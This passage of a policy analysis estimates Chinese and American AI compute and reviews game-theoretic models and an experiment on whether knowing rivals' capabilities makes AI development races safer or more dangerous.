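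A verified count of Huawei's 910C chips would not show how much work they do in practice. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 76% on paper. If the lower figure is right, China's 650,000 910Cs are worth about 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000, which would reduce the national total by about 5%. But they take the 60% as a share of the H100's theoretical maximum, and H100s themselves reach only 70% to 75% of that. On this reading, the 910C does slightly better relative to the H100 than its rating suggests. Weak software is probably a bigger handicap. Developers complain of frequent crashes, and ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips to run models and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

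### When a fact is worth knowing

A fact can be very uncertain and still not be worth learning. Someone who will carry an umbrella whatever the forecast gains nothing by checking it. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information:

Value of information = expected result of deciding after learning the fact − best expected result of deciding without it

The expected result is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Two simplified decisions show how the formula applies to chip counts. Their payoffs and probabilities are invented, and higher payoffs are better for the government making the decision.

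In the first, Washington is deciding whether to tighten export controls and does not know how much smuggling there has been.

| Choice | Little smuggling (70% likely) | Much smuggling (30% likely) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Leave the rules alone | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |

Washington would tighten controls without a count, and it would do the same whatever a perfect count showed. The expected value is 5.8 either way, so the count is worth 5.8 − 5.8 = 0, even though nobody knew how many chips smugglers had moved.

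Now suppose tightening does more harm. Patel, Doug and colleagues argue that letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad brings American companies profits, lets Washington monitor Chinese developers, and gives them less reason to switch to Chinese chips. If losing these benefits means that tightening yields 0 instead of 4 when there is little smuggling, the expected result of tightening falls to 3. Washington would still tighten if it had to decide without a count. But if a count showed little smuggling, it would now leave the rules alone and get 2. The expected result with a count is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4, so the count improves the expected result by 1.4.

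Whether Beijing will allow large-scale chip imports may matter more to Washington's decision than exactly how many chips have been smuggled in. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis by a Washington think tank, estimates that an American rule issued in January 2026 could permit exports of up to a million chips. A million H200s would add about as much compute to China as the difference between the low and high ends of the smuggling interval. Yet Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under that policy by November 2026, and Crawford notes that Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

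In the second decision, a government is considering an agreement to limit large training runs but fears that its rival will sign and then cheat.

| Choice | Rival complies (70% likely) | Rival cheats (30% likely) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the limit | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The government would accept, because accepting is better whenever the chance of cheating is below one third. If it knew for certain whether the rival would cheat, it would accept only when the rival would comply. Its expected result would then be 0.7 × 10 = 7, so this knowledge would be worth 6.

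Knowing the rival's chip total may not help the government decide, because 1.5 million and 3.0 million H100e are both far more than the rival needs to cheat once. If the government still puts the chance of cheating at 30% after learning the total, it accepts either way.

A count becomes useful when inspectors can compare it with what the rival declared. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they find many undeclared chips, which would raise the estimated chance of cheating to 60%. A clean count would lower it to 20%. The government would then refuse after a bad count and accept after a clean one. Accepting after a clean count has an expected result of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the expected result overall is 0.75 × 4 = 3. The count is now worth 2, a third of the value of knowing for certain whether the rival would cheat.

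The formula never gives a negative value for a single decision-maker, because they can always ignore the fact. It doesn't account for the rival changing its behavior in response to what the other side has learned.

### What could overturn the result

To match the United States in compute, China would need about 12.5 million more H100e than the central estimate. Secret domestic production on that scale is very unlikely. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC, the main maker of Huawei's logic dies, could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. But 12.5 million H100e would take about 16 million finished 910Cs, which would need about 130 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, ten times Chinese companies' stockpile of foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory.

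Hidden imports could not plausibly close the gap either. Even if all 3.4 million H100e in the "Other" category of Epoch AI's ownership data were in China, and analysts had wrongly counted them all as American, the United States would still have about 11 million H100e, more than twice China's total of about 4.8 million.

Rented chips are a more serious problem. ChinaTalk estimates about a million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives much wider bounds, from 670,000 to 9 million. If the true number were near 9 million, Chinese companies would be using more than half of the world's AI compute, which would reverse the ranking by use but not by location. The 9 million figure is an upper limit rather than a likely value, because it comes from subtracting American laboratories' use from the capacity of the large cloud providers,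 which also have many other customers. But a perfect count of the chips inside China would not rule it out.

The ranking could also depend on the unit. Counting each of China's 1.5 million H20s as a full H100, because they run finished models so well, would raise its total from 2.0 million to about 3.3 million. That is a bigger change than smuggling is likely to make, but it would not put China ahead. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. H100e may therefore become a steadily worse measure for comparing how many agents each country can run.

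Better algorithms could make the national total matter much less. If the other side's methods needed only a seventh as much compute as American ones, the American advantage in chips would disappear. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of three a year, so this would take a lead of about 21 months in methods. An advance that both sides had would not change the ranking, but it could make small hidden sites dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to reach its "enforcement breaking point", where a control stops working, before the monitoring of known chips does. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find would now need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of improvement, it could train an equally capable model in about 97 days after one year and about 32 days after two.

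## Would better knowledge of who is ahead change how rivals behave?

Better knowledge of who is ahead could make rivals more careful or more reckless. According to the main mathematical models of technology races, rivals cut corners to win if they learn that they are nearly level, but compete less if they learn that they are far apart. In models from 2026, rivals can also slow down together more easily if each can see what the other is doing.

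### A race that the best performer always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. The team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and precautions slow it down:

Performance = capability − safety

The team with the best performance always wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − enmity if a rival's AI works. So a team doesn't mind whose AI works if enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

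The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, assuming that neither team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning, and at these values it gains nothing by cutting safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weaker still. When teams know both capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong, and this happens more often than a win by a weak team. If the maximum capability is 4, the risk falls to 8% when teams know only their own capability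 and to 23% when they know both, so knowing the rival's capability almost triples the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a "curse of too much information", in which knowing more about rivals' capabilities raises the risk of disaster, but their formulas contain an exception. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when both teams' capabilities are known and 78% when each team knows only its own.

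### Adding luck

In real research the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore generalize the model to two states whose chances of winning depend on how far apart their performances are:

Chance that state A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−decisiveness × (A's performance − B's performance)))

Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If decisiveness is zero, each state has an equal chance of winning whatever it does. If it is infinite, the better performer always wins, as in the older model.

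The effect is easiest to see when two states know they are equally capable. Solving the model for this case gives each state a safety level of 2 ÷ (decisiveness × enmity), capped at 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety level of equal rivals | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
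| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 89% |

Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942, American and British officials were much more certain of what they needed to do. Spending on the bomb rose sharply, and scientists had already begun to conceal results they would once have published.

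### Close rivals and distant rivals

Learning a rival's capability can have opposite effects, depending on what that capability is. Suppose enmity is 0.9, the better performer always wins, and the weaker state has a capability of 0.5. The stronger state has a capability of 0.6 in the close case and 1.4 in the distant case.

If the states know both capabilities, the stronger one chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot respond to the gap, and it chooses a safety level equal to its own capability divided by (1 + enmity).

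| | Close rivals | Distant rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in capability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Winner's safety level if each state knows only its own capability | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Winner's safety level if both capabilities are known | 0.11 | 1 |
| Chance of disaster if each state knows only its own capability | 68% | 26% |
| Chance of disaster if both capabilities are known | 89% | 0% |

The close rivals become more dangerous because the stronger state has to keep its safety low enough that the weaker one would not gain by overtaking it. The highest such level is 0.11. At that level, the weaker state would have to cut its own safety to about 0.01 to overtake, leaving it a 1% chance of success. Letting the stronger state win is worth the same to it, because the stronger state has an 11% chance of success and the weaker one values that success a tenth as much as its own.

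Someone deciding whether to publish both capabilities would have to weigh these two cases. If they were equally likely, publication would lower the average chance of disaster from 47% to 44%. It would raise the average if the close case were more than about 56% likely.

Across all possible pairs of capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. With an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the threshold is a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, states that know they are close gain little by cutting safety, so they are fairly careful, while states that know only their own capability adjust much less as decisiveness falls.

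The exact switching point deserves little weight. At the same enmity and maximum capability, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% with or without public information when the better performer always wins. With a maximum capability of 2, the risk is 38% with public information and 30% without. So even in a completely decisive race, the harm from public information can range from negligible to substantial.

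### What the historical cases show

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with past technology races. During the missile gap, American officials built quickly because they thought they were far behind, and credible information about the real size of the Soviet force might have prevented the rush. But after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, Washington knew it had a close rival, and it sped up its troubled satellite program and reached orbit four months later.

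The missile case fits the theory only up to 1961, when satellites corrected the error. The United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles then and more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the buildup came after American officials knew they were far ahead. The Soviet Union also kept building and later overtook the United States.

The atomic bomb is a similar case. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat was in sight. Learning that a rival is far behind can remove the original reason for a race without stopping the organizations the race created.

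### An experiment with 338 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played a simple race in pairs. The analysis covers the choices of 338 people. Each player represented a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did.

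The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who were level split the prize. A winner could still lose everything in a setback:

Chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

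The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their willingness to take risks in a separate task also did not predict their choices in the race.

In exploratory analyses afterward, the researchers found that among tied players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a quarter lower for each step of lead, so players who fell behind were more likely to take risks.

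The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates instead associate being ahead with slightly more Unsafe choices. Players' choices were more strongly linked to the rival's last move, and that link appeared in every version, although it does not prove that the rival's move caused the response.

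The experiment also showed every player the rival's last choice, payoff, accumulated risk and progress. The results therefore suggest how people behave with this information, but not whether they would behave better or worse without it. A direct test would hide the rival's progress from half the pairs. Even that test would apply mainly to races in which a small lead wins the whole prize, because a lead of half a step was enough here.

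*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as players and extends it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme strategies than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human players in such a test.

### Seeing a rival stop

In the models with capability and safety levels, each side chooses once and cannot respond to the other, but real developers can. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said a pause would be very hard to enforce.

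*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a certain level of technology. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop too.

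A delay weakens this incentive. The first firm to stop falls behind while its rival, unaware, continues to advance and create danger. If news travels too slowly, it can be rational for both firms to race until disaster comes. In the simplest version of the model, this can happen when:

Average delay > (hazard − gain from own progress + loss from rival's progress) ÷ (discount rate × gain from own progress)

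The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes while the race continues. The gain is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and the loss is the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. In the paper's example, the hazard is 1, the gain 0.5, the loss 0.25 and the discount rate 0.1. If these are annual rates, the delay would have to exceed 15 years, or seven years with a hazard of 0.6, and almost any monitoring system would be faster than that.

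These long delays assume that each firm is certain the other would stop for the right reasons. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm might face a rival that will never stop. In the same example, suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop:

- If news takes more than about 28 months on average, the firms might stop together, or they might race until disaster.
- If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, they always race until disaster.
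- If it takes less than about 7 months, it can pay to stop first. Even with instant news, though, two willing firms might still race forever, with a probability of up to about 30%.

Improving the monitoring from very slow to moderately fast therefore makes matters worse, because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. But in this example the problem arises only when each firm thinks there is between about a 7% and 12% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If they think the chance is higher, they can still stop together even with faster monitoring.

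### A hidden lead

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine the delay before outsiders can see a developer's internal progress. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger until the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, so the firms can avoid disaster by "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety research.

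Suppose that both firms have been pacing and one secretly begins to race. Its rival cannot see the faster progress until the firm deploys the resulting models. By then, the firm has built up a lead:

Hidden lead = deployment delay × (1 − speed of safety research)

If a firm doing safety research advances half as fast as one that is racing, and deployment takes six months, the hidden lead is worth three months of racing. The rival can start racing as soon as it notices, but it cannot recover the lost ground if the first firm keeps racing.

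The length of the delay affects whether pacing can last only when the danger is in a middle range. There, pacing can last only if the delay is below a certain limit. If the danger is lower, pacing fails even with a very short delay, because racing is worth the risk. If the danger is higher, pacing can last with any delay.

The longest delay that permits pacing depends heavily on the assumptions. In both of the following cases, the hazard stays constant once the leader has passed the safe level, and safety research runs at half of racing speed. The limit is about three months with a discount rate of 3 a year, a hazard of 0.75, and profits that grow at a rate of 2 with a firm's own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. It is about four and a half years with a discount rate of 0.3, a hazard of 0.2, and profits a quarter as sensitive to progress. The model therefore gives a reason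 to shorten the delay, but no practical figure for how short it has to be.

An outside evaluator inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on internal progress. Racing remains possible with any delay, though, because a firm that expects its rival to race will generally race too. The model also assumes that an AI system creates no danger before it is deployed. An accident during internal use would break that assumption and make early disclosure more important.

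### If chip totals are known but unreleased models are not

None of these models covers rivals who know each other's chip totals but not each other's unreleased AI systems. The closest substitute is to consider what each kind of information would add.

A verified chip count would probably calm rivals more than alarm them. The American lead in compute is so large that no plausible count would make the two countries look nearly level. If compute were all that mattered, the rivals would be far enough apart that the leader could be careful without losing its lead, and the follower would gain little by cutting back on safety.

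However, a large gap can frighten the side that is behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that might attack because it fears what its rival would do with a decisive advantage in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave such attacks out of their model. They also cite work by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A single count would add little to this fear, since China already knows roughly how far behind it is. A series of counts could add more if it showed that the gap was growing quickly.

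Information about unreleased models could be much more alarming than chip totals. Released Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so the unreleased models might be close too. If inspectors reported that a Chinese laboratory had an unreleased model as good as America's best, an American laboratory might shorten its safety tests to avoid falling behind. Chip totals alone would not prompt this, because they make the two countries look much further apart than their models do.

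The argument for disclosing internal progress is that secrecy can lead each side to overestimate the other. An American official who doesn't know what Chinese laboratories have built may assume that they match American ones and push for faster development. Learning that they are a year behind would remove that reason to hurry. Disclosure would also reveal a secret effort to speed up before it produced a large lead.

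These arguments partly conflict because they assume different kinds of race. If each side acts only once, it can use information about its rival only to decide how hard to compete, but if the sides can respond to each other, they can also use it to reward restraint and punish breaches. Formal verification would take place under an agreement, which is closer to the second case. But if the agreement collapsed, both governments would still know what the inspectors had found. If they were nearly level at that point, they would enter an unrestrained race knowing how close they were, which is when such a race is most dangerous.

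The effect of disclosure also depends on decisiveness, meaning whether a small lead settles the competition. AI methods currently spread between laboratories within months, which suggests that a small lead rarely does. If that continues, the models imply that openness about capability is better. But if leaders come to believe that the first country to reach some level of AI will pull away before others can copy it, they will act as if decisiveness were high, whether or not they are right, and disclosing a close contest would be riskier.

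Some information would help each side trust the other without showing exactly who was ahead. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly beneficial, while openness about capability might tighten the competition. An agreement could therefore require developers to report whether they had stayed below an agreed limit and completed their safety tests, but not how their internal models scored. A rival would then see restraint, as the models of stopping and pacing require. But if the limit were set close to the best existing models, even these reports would reveal roughly where each side stood.

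A rival's beliefs about the danger may matter as much as its capabilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a possible moratorium on superintelligence. It conjectures that countries' choices would depend partly on what they know about how harmful other countries believe unaligned AI would be, but leaves the question to future work. A government that learned its rival was equally afraid of a disaster would have more reason to expect that rival to stop.

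How a government gets its information can also change the result. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying tends to narrow the gap between competitors and increase their enmity. In the completely decisive race, a leader with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If spying cuts the gap to 0.2 and raises enmity to 0.9, the safety level falls to 0.22, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 78%. A government that voluntarily declared the same facts might avoid the increase in enmity, but the gap could still narrow if those facts helped its rival catch up.

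Knowing who is ahead may also do little if the rewards of winning are too large. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they understand the danger and reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Better information about who is ahead would therefore not necessarily stop them. The paper instead covers ways to change the incentives, such as merging competitors, regulating their resources or helping them make binding commitments.
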